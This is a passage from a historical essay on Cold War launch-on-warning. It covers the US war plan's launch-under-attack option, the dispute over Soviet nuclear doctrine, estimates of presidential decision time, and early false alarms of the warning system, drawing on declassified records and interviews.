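By the early 1970s some officials were talking about launch on warning as though it were already available. At a meeting of a government advisory committee on arms control in January 1971, Commander James Martin said the president would have "about 20 minutes" during a Soviet missile attack to decide whether to launch on warning. Burr thinks Martin's matter-of-fact tone suggests the war plan already contained such an option.

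Harold Brown, a former Secretary of the Air Force, was at the same meeting, but in May he wrote to Kissinger that the United States could achieve a launch-on-warning capability "relatively easily" in the mid-1970s, as though it did not yet have one. Burr supposes that Brown was unaware of existing practice. Brown may also have been thinking of warning systems as well as fast missiles, since he wanted the warning to be "unambiguous" and the first operational satellite was only just entering service.

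Blair's recollections of his service as a launch officer from 1972 to 1974 are the best evidence of that practice. He told the National Security Archive that "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing". *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reports that the crews' drills tested how quickly they could carry out a launch order after Strategic Air Command learned of a Soviet attack.

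This is one man's memory, recorded decades later, though it agrees with the changes to checklists and reaction times that the planners had proposed in 1968. It is better evidence of what crews practiced than of what the war plan contained, because a launch officer must carry out a valid order the same way whether the president has acted on a satellite report or on news that a city has been destroyed.

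American officials publicly distanced themselves from launch on warning. During arms talks in May 1970, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviet delegation that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had said he hoped no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy. Smith thought that a little Soviet uncertainty might help deter an attack, but that a mistaken Soviet view of American policy would be more dangerous.

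In the mid-1970s the Air Force proposed to demonstrate the capability openly by launching a Minuteman from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to a warning from a Defense Support Program satellite. Wallace Henderson, a Pentagon official who generally supported the plan, wrote that the test would "add credibility" to the department's statements that it could launch on warning. It might also ease worries about Minuteman's vulnerability. His one reservation was that it might "revive emotional responses in Congress". Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth canceled the test, perhaps because he thought it too controversial.

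### Into the war plan

Brown became Carter's Secretary of Defense in 1977, and the administration began a review of nuclear strategy. By 1978, Pentagon analysts apparently considered the launch-on-warning capability operational, though they criticized relying on it. The separate targeting review recommended a launch-under-attack option only for ICBMs. The reviewers wanted the missiles aimed at a broad range of military and command targets and hoped to limit civilian deaths, which they thought would make the Soviet Union less likely to retaliate against American cities.

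The recommendations Brown reviewed called for the option to be ready in 1981 or 1982, and for planners to keep it out of the war plan until it fitted with the other options. Yet it entered SIOP-5D, a new version of the plan, on 1 October 1979. It is unclear why it was added so early. Strategic Air Command may have begun with a cruder version, since William Odom complained that autumn that the option targeted Soviet silos and some conventional military forces, not the broad range of targets the review had recommended.

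The date comes from a December 1979 paper on targeting doctrine by two Strategic Air Command colonels, Kearl and Locke. The Air Force released a censored copy after an appeal, and Burr published it in 2001 as the first official confirmation that the option existed.

Planners first classed launch under attack as a selective option because it committed only the Minuteman force. Strategic Air Command then persuaded Brown that Minuteman alone could not achieve the war plan's objectives. During the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine-launched missiles, which made launch under attack a Major Attack Option.

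This expansion was a way of striking more targets at once. Minuteman's vulnerability does not explain it, because submarines at sea did not need to fire within half an hour to save their missiles, and bombers could already take off on warning without committing to an attack. It also undercut the original hope of limiting the Soviet response, because a president who chose the expanded option would be starting a much larger nuclear attack.

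Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) in July 1980. The text, which the State Department published as *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, reaffirmed that the United States would not "rely on" launching nuclear weapons on warning. But it also ordered "appropriate pre-planning" to give the president that option, especially for ICBMs vulnerable to a first strike. Burr describes this as a concession to Brown. Odom, who had helped shape the directive, wanted officers to draw up attacks as a war developed instead of choosing from a prepared list. Parts of PD-59 soon leaked to the press, but the launch-on-warning option never did, according to the National Security Archive.

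In 1981 Reagan replaced PD-59 with *National Security Decision Directive Number 13* (NSDD-13). The directive limited Carter's policy of not relying on launch on warning to irrevocable launches. It also dropped his explicit instruction to prepare such an option for the ICBMs and instead emphasized keeping Soviet planners uncertain. In 2019 the National Security Archive judged that this wording appeared to prohibit launching ICBMs on warning, though not the launch-under-attack option already in the SIOP. A year later Burr read it as leaving some leeway for a rapid ICBM launch. Burr's reading fits later events better, because the option stayed in the plan and grew.

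Neither directive reliably shows how the missiles would have been used. The military staff that wrote the SIOP worked in Omaha, far from Washington, and civilians did not check whether its plans followed the president's instructions. Burr reports that some attacks supposedly designed to spare cities would have destroyed them. The planners also believed civilians did not need to know how the staff would preserve the ability to launch on warning or under attack. Pentagon civilians gained some control over the planning only in the mid-1980s.

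The documents that would settle the main uncertainties are still classified, heavily censored or missing. Historians do not know when planners first believed they could launch on warning, though Blair thought the capability had developed gradually. They also do not know how SIOP-5D defined the option or whether it required confirmation of a nuclear explosion. The Joint Chiefs' definition, which places the launch before the first impact, suggests that it did not. Censors have blacked out most of a Carter-era critique that called launch on warning "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective". Blair's own study of the subject for the Office of Technology Assessment was so highly classified that the National Security Archive had still not found it by 2019.

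## Did the Soviet Union plan to launch on warning?

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union could probably have launched on warning, but the better evidence suggests that its leaders planned to wait for the first nuclear explosions on their territory. American records give the date when a launch option entered the US war plan, but no comparable Soviet document is known. Two specialists who spoke to people from the Soviet nuclear forces and missile programs reached opposite conclusions.

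According to the National Security Archive, Blair argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that launch on warning became central to the Soviet posture as warning systems improved. He drew on conversations with American and Russian experts, including Russian officers who had served in missile crews and on submarines. Podvig, however, maintains that Soviet planners rejected launch on warning and built a command system that let the leadership wait. He relies largely on Gennady Khromov, the official who wrote down the three Soviet strike terms, and on Valery Yarynich, a former rocket forces officer who wrote a book on nuclear command.

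Blair and Podvig agreed on a good deal about the Soviet command system but disagreed about how the leadership meant to use it. Blair wrote in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* that the system's safety features "often exceeded U.S. standards". Podvig concedes that the system could technically have carried out a launch based on warning data alone.

### The choice to ride out an attack

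The first Soviet ballistic missiles could not have been launched on warning, because they stood on duty without warheads. According to Podvig, a special directorate of the Defense Ministry kept the warheads in storage from 1958. If an order came, its staff would have had to take a warhead out, drive it to the missile and attach it. The Soviet Union did not keep bombers on alert with nuclear weapons either. The main exception was the navy, whose crews took charge of nuclear weapons once the weapons were aboard.

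The Soviet Union stopped keeping ICBM warheads separate from their missiles in the second half of the 1960s, when it began putting the missiles in silos. Specialists installed the warhead once the missile was in place, then handed the armed weapon to its crew. The crews could now launch quickly, but nobody had given much thought to when they should do so. The armed forces assumed that a crisis would give them time to raise readiness, and that enough missiles would either survive an attack or be fired first.

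Rival design bureaus were promoting new missiles that suited different ideas of nuclear war, and their dispute, nicknamed the "small civil war", forced the government to choose a strategy. A high-level commission recommended what Podvig calls a "deep second strike", which meant riding out an attack before retaliating. This strategy required hardened silos and favored missiles with several warheads, since each surviving missile could then hit several targets.

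Podvig thinks the planners rejected launch on warning at this point for two main reasons. American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough for a disarming strike, so the Soviet Union could count on many of its ICBMs surviving. It also had no forward radars like the American ones in Greenland and England, and its radars on Soviet soil would have detected incoming missiles too late for a considered decision. Satellites could provide a second, independent report of an attack, but Podvig thinks they would not have given the leadership more time to decide, because the radar report would still have come late.

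Launch on warning also met political resistance. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin opposed both pre-emption and launch on warning. Soviet witnesses recalled that he "very categorically prohibited to even discuss that question". Their recollection supports Podvig's account and comes from outside his usual sources, though the ban also suggests that someone had wanted to discuss the question.

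### The preliminary command

Soviet designers split the decision to retaliate into two orders. Leaders could give the first on warning of an attack, but the second was supposed to come only after explosions.

In Podvig's reconstruction, the early-warning system would report an alarm and indicate its scale, from "a single target" to "a massive launch". After the General Staff validated the alarm, its duty officer would set up a secure conference call. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use portable terminals, the "nuclear briefcases", to send the preliminary command, which made a launch physically possible.

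Podvig thinks the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes a similar rule in the present Russian system, which requires codes from at least two of the three briefcases.

The preliminary command did not launch anything, so the leaders could send it on evidence too weak to justify a nuclear war. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leadership would decide whether to order a launch only after that confirmation. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

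If the leaders waited, the first explosions might kill them or cut them off from the missiles. The preliminary command therefore also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. It could send its order by several routes, including Perimeter, a backup system that used rockets to transmit launch orders to the silos after a decapitating strike.

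This procedure protected against false warnings better than a second sensor would have, because two sensors can both be wrong, but a false warning cannot produce a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. Partly for this reason, Podvig considers the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 less dangerous than most accounts suggest.

The preliminary command was a physical barrier, but the wait for explosions seems to have been only a rule. Podvig describes no device that would have stopped frightened leaders from sending the preliminary command and then, a minute later, the launch order. If Khromov was right about the rule, the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, but its leaders could still have done so.

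### Hardening the missiles

By the early 1980s, riding out an attack looked less safe to Soviet officials. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compared American intelligence judgments with the recollections of former Soviet officials, many of whom Hines had interviewed. One of them, Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defense industry, said the Soviets estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal. Nearly all the Soviet officials said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They pointed to its accurate multiple warheads and to the Pershing II, a new missile in Europe that could hit Soviet command posts with very little warning.

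Some Soviet military experts doubted that their country could retaliate at all. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The rocket forces' research institute put the figure at 10 percent. Kalashnikov partly blamed poor communications, such as the single military cable that connected Moscow with the Far East.

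These figures are hard to reconcile with Podvig's claim that Soviet planners were confident of retaliating. But Podvig said this confidence depended on launch orders getting through, which Kalashnikov doubted. Planners may also have been content with a small retaliatory force. According to a Soviet document that Podvig cites, an attack would destroy roughly 85 percent of the country's mobile launchers, but the missiles on the rest could still destroy 80 American targets. If planners were satisfied with that, they had less reason to launch quickly than if they had wanted to save most of their missiles.

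The Soviet Union responded by preparing for launch from under attack. The missiles had to survive explosions near their silos and fly out through dust, debris and radiation while more warheads were arriving. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began a large program to harden every part of its strategic forces, from the electronics to the bodies of the missiles. Engineers tried to make sure an ICBM could still launch after warheads had hit the neighboring silos. A new version of the heavy SS-18 missile had a black coating that apparently helped it pass through a nuclear cloud. Khromov said the program cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s.

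This spending is some of the best evidence for Podvig's account, because a state that expected to launch its missiles before the first warhead landed would have had less use for such protection. The evidence isn't conclusive, since hardening would also have helped a state that hoped to launch on warning but feared that the order would come late.

The Soviet Union was also relying more on early warning at the time. Podvig links this to launch from under attack, since the leaders needed an alarm before they could send the preliminary command and prepare the forces. But better warning would have been just as useful for the policy Blair described.

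### What Soviet officials told the Americans

Georgy Arbatov, the head of a Soviet institute that studied the United States, made the plainest statement in favor of launch on warning. At a conference in 1969, he and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of Kissinger's staff, discussed the threat that the Soviet SS-9 missile posed to American silos. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, Arbatov said there was little to worry about because a side that received warning of an attack "would simply empty out its silos by launching a counter-strike at once". Sonnenfeldt was surprised, called this dangerous, and questioned whether it was existing doctrine.

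In April 1970, during talks about a possible ban on multiple warheads, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that new warning systems would let governments fire their missiles before the enemy struck the silos. A few weeks later Gerard Smith, his American counterpart, asked whether governments should really plan to launch on "possibly fallible" signals. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, resented the question. He told an American general that the American, "as a military man", ought to know the answer, and later suggested that American military manuals assumed launch on warning.

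The Soviet Union had no working early-warning system when Semenov and Arbatov made these statements. Its first early-warning complex, with radars near Murmansk and Riga and a command post near Moscow, became operational in August 1970, according to Ryabikhin. That was four months after Semenov spoke, and Arbatov had spoken even earlier. They may have been describing what they expected to happen, or trying to make the SS-9 seem less threatening. If American silos would be empty when Soviet warheads arrived, Washington had less reason to complain about missiles that could destroy the silos.

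Ogarkov's comment is better evidence of what he believed about the United States than of Soviet plans. It shows that a senior Soviet general regarded launch on warning as a normal military idea, which counts somewhat against Podvig's argument. But generals study many options that their governments reject, and at about this time the political leadership was choosing to ride out an attack.

### Missiles ready in three minutes

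Blair seems to get more direct support from the intelligence report to President Carter that up to 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready in about three minutes. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts had previously thought that only a small part of the force kept its guidance gyroscopes running all the time.

Americans drew different conclusions from the report. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought fast missiles both made launch on warning feasible and encouraged Soviet leaders to see their ICBMs as their "prime retaliatory force". William Odom, the White House aide who later opposed the American launch option, was more worried that the United States would have little notice if the Soviet Union prepared its forces to attack.

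Podvig offered the Archive a third explanation. He said a Soviet ICBM could launch two and a half to three minutes after surviving a nuclear strike. It would pause for 90 seconds after the blast, and the launch would take another 60. In that case, the three minutes began with an explosion rather than a warning. He also thought the Soviet Union might not have deployed missiles with constantly spinning gyroscopes until the early 1980s, so the American report may have been premature.

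A missile that can launch in three minutes is useful for a surprise attack, for launch on warning and for launch from under attack. Only a state that planned to ride out the whole attack would not need that speed, and even that state might want it in case the plan changed. The report shows that the Soviet Union probably had, or would soon have, missiles fast enough for Blair's account to be true, but it cannot show what would have prompted the order to launch.

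### What the interviews show

The strongest support for Blair comes from former Soviet officials. Hines concluded that Soviet officers would have preferred to strike first but deeply doubted they could. This led to "extensive preparations for launch-on-tactical-warning" as well as for pure retaliation. Burr and Savranskaya, who published a Pentagon-sponsored study based on Hines's interviews, likewise report that defense leaders came to put more emphasis on launch on warning.

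Translation makes these statements hard to interpret. Hines equates the "retaliatory-meeting" strike, a literal rendering of *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, with the American launch under attack. The American term means a launch before the first impact, but Khromov's means a launch after it, so the officials may have meant launching only after the first explosions. Hines's summary is not enough to determine which they meant.

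Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, disagreed with both Blair and Podvig. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, because well-informed leaders did not believe their system could ride out an attack and respond effectively. He called the retaliatory-meeting strike a much less attractive fall-back, since it would let the United States launch its arsenal. According to Burr and Savranskaya, pre-emption was never part of official doctrine but remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Fast missiles would also have been useful for pre-emption.

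Podvig's view is harder to reconcile with the account of Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general who had directed the rocket forces' research institute. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) lists launch on warning among the three kinds of strike that the Cold War produced, alongside a first strike and retaliation, and says that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever said it would rely mostly on retaliation. His article first appeared in Russian, but his meaning is clear even if a term was mistranslated, because he describes a decision based on satellite and radar data before enemy missiles land. However, he was writing mainly about Russia in 2015, and he does not say which kind of strike Soviet planners preferred. He also thought that mobile missiles and better-protected submarines pointed to preparations for a guaranteed second strike.

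Another recollection casts doubt on whether the Soviet leadership was ready to decide within minutes. General Andriian Danilevich, an adviser to the chief of the General Staff, told Hines about an exercise in 1972 in which Brezhnev had to press a button to order retaliation. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked the defense minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. Danilevich said that the political leaders took part in no other nuclear exercise through 1990. If so, the men on the conference call would have had almost no practice making the decision.

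This testimony is weaker evidence than a war plan would be. Podvig describes the Soviet record as fragmentary and says much of it comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Hines found that his witnesses contradicted each other on details such as how many minutes a launch would take, though they tended to agree on larger aims. They were speaking years later, and some may have wanted their country to look more cautious than it had been. Blair's Russian launch officers knew how quickly they had to carry out an order but may not have known what the General Staff waited for before sending it.

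### Did both sides move to launch on warning?

Both superpowers prepared to launch faster, but the evidence does not show that both adopted launch on warning. The American option allowed a launch before the first impact, while the Soviet option, on the best available account, allowed one only from the first impact onward. In practice the two launch times might have been only minutes apart, since missiles from submarines or from Europe could land well before ICBMs. But Soviet leaders would have known from the first explosion that the warning was real.

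Podvig's case is strongest for the 1970s, when the Soviet Union had chosen to ride out an attack, lacked satellites in regular service and faced less accurate American missiles. It is weaker for the 1980s because by then the satellites were working, Soviet leaders were more afraid of a first strike, and the procedure still depended on people following a rule. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed data on a missile launch as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons, but that does not establish what Soviet planners intended decades earlier.

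The preliminary command made an accidental Soviet launch less likely, but it could not reassure American planners because Washington did not know about the Soviet safeguards. American intelligence could observe new missiles, radars and satellites, but not a barrier inside the command system or a rule about waiting for explosions. According to Podvig, Moscow never tried to explain the procedure. He doubts that an explanation would have helped, because Americans were already skeptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

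## How many minutes did leaders have to decide?

An American president facing an attack by Soviet ICBMs would probably have had about ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the warheads arrived. If Soviet submarines had fired from near the American coast, he might have had almost none. Soviet leaders would probably have had less time than the Americans because their warning systems were weaker.

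These figures come from adding up steps that nobody has carried out in a real attack. They differ most for the steps after the president's decision. Estimates of the time needed to get a Minuteman safely away range from 7 to 18 minutes.

### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

A Soviet ICBM's flight lasted 30 minutes, but the president had much less time than that to decide how to respond. Sensors first had to detect the launch, and the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the warning center in Colorado, had to judge whether the report was real. Officers then had to get the president and his advisers onto a conference call and brief him on the attack and his choices. After he decided, the launch crews had to receive, check and carry out the order, and their missiles had to fly clear of the Soviet warheads' explosions.

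*Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a secret McDonnell Douglas study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, estimated how long warning and launch would take. The new warning satellites would report an attack to NORAD and the Pentagon within 2 minutes of launch, and the northern radars would report it after 12 to 15 minutes. Once the president had decided, staff would need 4 minutes to prepare and transmit the order, and crews would need 11 minutes to decode it, verify it and launch. A Minuteman would then be vulnerable for nearly 3 more minutes while its engines burned, so it would be safe about 18 minutes after the president's decision.

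Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, takes a later estimate from Blair's 1993 book. About 20 minutes would remain before impact when NORAD gave its briefing on the threat. Transmission and launch would take 5 to 10 minutes, leaving perhaps 10 for the decision. Ford gives no separate times for the conference calls or the president's own briefing, so any time they took after NORAD's report would reduce those 10 minutes. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite a similar post-Cold War limit of "at most twelve minutes" for the president.

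### Three minutes or eleven for the crews?

The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the 11 minutes for the crews the "most surprising" delay. A good crew needed less time, but the Air Force had set the interval so that even the slowest crew would finish before anyone launched.

There were two reasons for the standard. The five launch control centers in each squadron were linked, and any of them could cancel another's launch command. A crew still processing the order had to cancel the others' commands. The missiles also needed a common starting time so that their warheads would arrive in the right sequence and not destroy one another over the target. The analysts understood that the standard had once been 6 minutes, but some crews could not meet it. They also acknowledged that they lacked detailed information about Minuteman's command system.

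Blair told the National Security Archive that the analysts were mistaken and that launching a Minuteman took three minutes at most. He thought 11 minutes might have been the standard in the late 1960s, but not afterwards. He began serving as a launch officer the year after the study appeared, which makes him the better witness for the 1970s. Ford reports that in the late Cold War about 90 percent of the Minuteman force could launch within three minutes of an authenticated order, but this figure also comes from Blair, so it doesn't independently confirm his memory.

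According to the National Security Archive, RAND reported in 1975 that Minutemen could reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Those seven minutes covered sending the order, the crews' work and the climb. If the climb took about three minutes, as McDonnell Douglas estimated, four were left for the other two steps. That fits Blair's three minutes for the crews if the order took about one minute to send.

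The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Blair's covers only the launch, while RAND's runs from the president's decision until the missile is high above its silo. But even over the same interval, RAND's estimate is 11 minutes shorter than McDonnell Douglas's, probably mostly because of the older rule about waiting for the slowest crew.

| Step in an ICBM attack | Estimated time | Source |
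|---|---|---|
| Satellite report | 1.5 to 2 minutes after launch | McDonnell Douglas |
| Radar report | 12 to 15 minutes after launch | McDonnell Douglas |
| NORAD's assessment and briefing | complete about 10 minutes after launch | implied by Ford |
| Conference calls, president's briefing and decision | about 10 to 12 minutes | Ford; Brown and Lewis |
| Transmission of the order | about 1 to 4 minutes | implied by RAND and Blair; McDonnell Douglas |
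| Crew action | 2 to 11 minutes | Brown and Lewis; McDonnell Douglas |
| Missile's escape | about 3 minutes | McDonnell Douglas |

The time left depended on whether the president waited for radar to confirm the satellite report. On RAND's timing, he would have had about 21 minutes for the assessment, calls, briefing and decision if he acted on the satellite report alone, and 8 to 11 minutes if he waited for radar. On McDonnell Douglas's timing, he would have had about 10 minutes without radar confirmation and none with it. With the slower crews, requiring two kinds of sensor to agree would therefore have made it impossible to launch on warning of an ICBM attack.

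### Submarines near the coast

Submarine-launched missiles could reach the Minuteman fields much sooner. McDonnell Douglas put the flight at about 8 minutes to Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri and at most about 14 minutes to the northernmost fields. Even with satellite warning and an instant decision by the president, the first Minuteman would not be safe until about 19 minutes after the attack began. A return to the 6-minute standard for crews would have cut this to about 14 minutes. On RAND's faster timing, the northern fields would have had up to 5 minutes for all the steps between warning and decision, and Whiteman would have had none.

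Leaders who missed this deadline would not necessarily have lost the missiles, because the submarines could only pin them down with explosions overhead until the ICBMs arrived. The analysts calculated that pinning them down for 20 minutes would require a Soviet force of at least 900 missiles on 56 submarines. They concluded that the Soviet Union could start such an attack but would not be able to sustain one until several years later. If Minutemen were launched at intervals through the gaps, some would be lost but many would escape.

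The threat to Washington was more urgent. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a missile would take 5 to 10 minutes to reach the capital, which left 3 to 8 minutes after a satellite report. In that time, officers had to assess the warning, then find and brief the president, who had to decide and get an order out before he was killed. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) quotes a 1978 finding by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that a president in Washington could command his forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, "but not both".

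In the Congressional Budget Office study *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981) pointed out that spending more on warning systems would give the president more information but no more time to decide. If he died, officials would first have to identify and locate a successor.

In mid-1981 the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied whether the command system could carry out a launch under attack. In one scenario, apparently with American forces already on full alert, attacks on the command system began just 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile left the water. The National Security Archive quotes the conclusion that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time, and the probability of assured execution was "extremely low".

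The 3.5-minute figure looks like a worst case. It is shorter than the usual estimates for a missile's flight to Washington and close to McDonnell Douglas's shortest estimate, just under 4 minutes to the nearest bomber bases. That estimate assumed unusually low, flat missile paths, which the Soviet Union had not tested by 1971. Burr also asks whether American officials exaggerated the threat, since the Navy could hunt Soviet submarines in the Atlantic.

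The finding concerned getting an order out before the command system came under attack, and did not mean that the United States could not retaliate. According to the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that massive retaliation after a Soviet first strike was still assured, though it might be less coordinated. Hamre and colleagues likewise thought in October 1981 that the system could support a "prompt and massive response", which is harder to reconcile with the Joint Chiefs' finding. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a president could not count on launching before submarine missiles hit the command system.

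### Moscow's warning time

Without forward radars, the Soviet Union would have detected an attack late. The best estimates of warning time are for Russia in 2015, after its last early-warning satellites had failed. Cartwright, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, and Dvorkin, a retired rocket forces general, estimated in *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) that Russian radars would detect a missile 10 to 15 minutes after launch. They thought Russian leaders would have only 10 minutes to respond to a missile launched from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea, and that American systems would give U.S. leaders about twice as long.

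These estimates also roughly apply to the 1970s, when the Soviet Union likewise had no early-warning satellites in regular service and its radars were older. If an American ICBM took 30 minutes to arrive and a Soviet missile took 3 to launch, the Soviet command had 12 to 17 minutes after the radar report for the General Staff's checks, the conference call, the decision and the orders. Satellites later gave warning sooner, but in Podvig's view they added little time for the decision.

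In late 1983, the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. American officials gave the missile's range as about 1,100 miles, too short to reach Moscow, which was roughly 1,250 miles away. Soviet officials said it could reach the city and spoke of flight times well under ten minutes. On an ordinary ballistic path, a flight of 1,100 miles takes about ten minutes, so the shortest Soviet figures probably overstated the danger to Moscow itself. But the Pershing could reach command posts farther west, and Soviet planners could not be sure that the stated range was true. The American press also reported fears about the missile, as in a December 1983 New York Times article headlined "Pershings Stir Accidental War Fears".

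The Soviet procedure probably required three leaders to confer, which would have been very hard to do during a flight of ten minutes or less. According to Ford, Blair himself thought that launch on warning was probably incompatible with the Politburo's habit of deciding collectively. If Podvig is right, though, the three leaders only had to send the preliminary command before the Pershings landed, rather than order a launch. That command would let others retaliate if the three were killed.

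### Choices made in advance

With so few minutes available, a president could do little more than choose from attacks that others had already planned. This was partly because of the missiles' design. The first Minutemen could store only one target each, according to Builder and colleagues. Minuteman II could store eight and had 100 war-plan options, but planners still had to prepare those options, and more options take longer to explain.

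The McDonnell Douglas analysts doubted that a president would know his options well enough to choose quickly, and thought he would want to consult others first. They therefore judged launch on warning potentially feasible only after a period of crisis, when leaders could move to safety, review the options and settle on a response. A president who did this would have made much of his decision before the attack, based on what he imagined it might look like, and would spend the last minutes mainly checking whether the real attack was similar.

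Some people had also suggested setting a threshold for the size of an attack, below which the United States would not launch. This would protect against responding to a single stray missile, but it would also replace part of the president's judgment with a number chosen in peacetime.

Checklists have a similar effect on the people who advise the president. Brown and Lewis describe a fixed sequence in which warning crews identify and characterize the attack, and senior commanders then list the president's options and their consequences. This routine saves time and guards against forgotten steps, but its writers decide in advance which questions are worth asking, and an officer with two minutes left is unlikely to raise a new one.

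The third way to save time is to let someone else give the order. In 1978 Pentagon analysts reviewing launch under attack wrote that confidence in the tactic would require a way to transfer authority quickly to a "properly briefed and survivable figure" if communications with the president failed. The president and his possible successors would need to understand the warning systems thoroughly. The analysts did not doubt that a president could decide that quickly, but they objected to a policy that would force him to.

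Delegation can also give a president more time. If he knows that a successor or a commander in an airborne post can retaliate after his death, he has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Strategic Air Command kept such a post, called Looking Glass, in the air at all times, and the Soviet reserve command post served a similar purpose. But delegation also lets more people start a nuclear war, and the person who gives the order may know less about the attack than the president did. McDonnell Douglas's analysts, writing for the American government, could not establish when Looking Glass would take control.

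## What happened when the warning was false?

In every false alarm on the public record, someone recognized the mistake before any leader ordered a launch, usually within minutes. None of the American alarms up to October 1980 led to the conference call that would have brought in the president, but in response to some of them, bomber crews went to their aircraft and command planes took off.

Popular accounts of several incidents exaggerate how close the superpowers came to war. But the causes were so varied that fixing one fault did little to prevent the next false alarm.

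### The moon over Norway

On 5 October 1960, the radar station at Thule in Greenland detected the moon rising over Norway and reported it as dozens of Soviet missiles heading for North America. The station had been working for only five days. The false report put NORAD on its highest level of alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, which takes this detail from the Union of Concerned Scientists.

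A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, so it can arrive after the radar has sent a later pulse and look like that pulse's echo from something much closer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the staff quickly understood the mistake. Neither account mentions any movement of bombers or missiles.

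In March 1978, President Carter's national security adviser told him in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (Brzezinski, 1978) that there had been seven false alarms since the northern radars began operating, most recently in December 1976. Each time, NORAD's commander had formally assessed his confidence in the warning as "no".

### Thousands of conferences

The count of seven leaves out most of the false signals that officers had to sort through. Two senators published a fuller count in October 1980, after the chairman of the Armed Services Committee asked them to investigate that summer's alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described how four command posts judged a warning together by telephone: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and an alternate center in Maryland.

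The duty officers first compared their data in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first measures to protect the forces. The president would join only at the last stage, a missile attack conference.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
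|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences followed either a real signal or a change in the position or settings of a sensor. Warning satellites compare each source of heat with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, and some natural sources look similar. Engineers could have made the satellites less sensitive, but the satellites might then have missed a launch. The Soviet Union also conducted about 50 to 60 test launches a year, according to a June 1980 background paper published by the National Security Archive. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of the warnings, but a few lasted long enough for Strategic Air Command to alert its crews or start engines.

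The senators' figures are a good count of the errors that the system was built to handle, but they leave out false messages produced by the computers and communications equipment, the kind of error that caused its most serious alarms. NORAD's spokesmen said such messages might occur two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of them before June 1980.

### Test data on live screens

The first of the four threat assessment conferences was at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, two days after the launch-under-attack option entered the war plan. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile "with high confidence", apparently headed for a point 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

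Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The duty officers had considered a further call with Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, the warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that earlier false warnings had not looked like this. The screens showed the pattern of an all-out attack on American command centers, bombers and missiles because they were displaying a scenario written to test the system.

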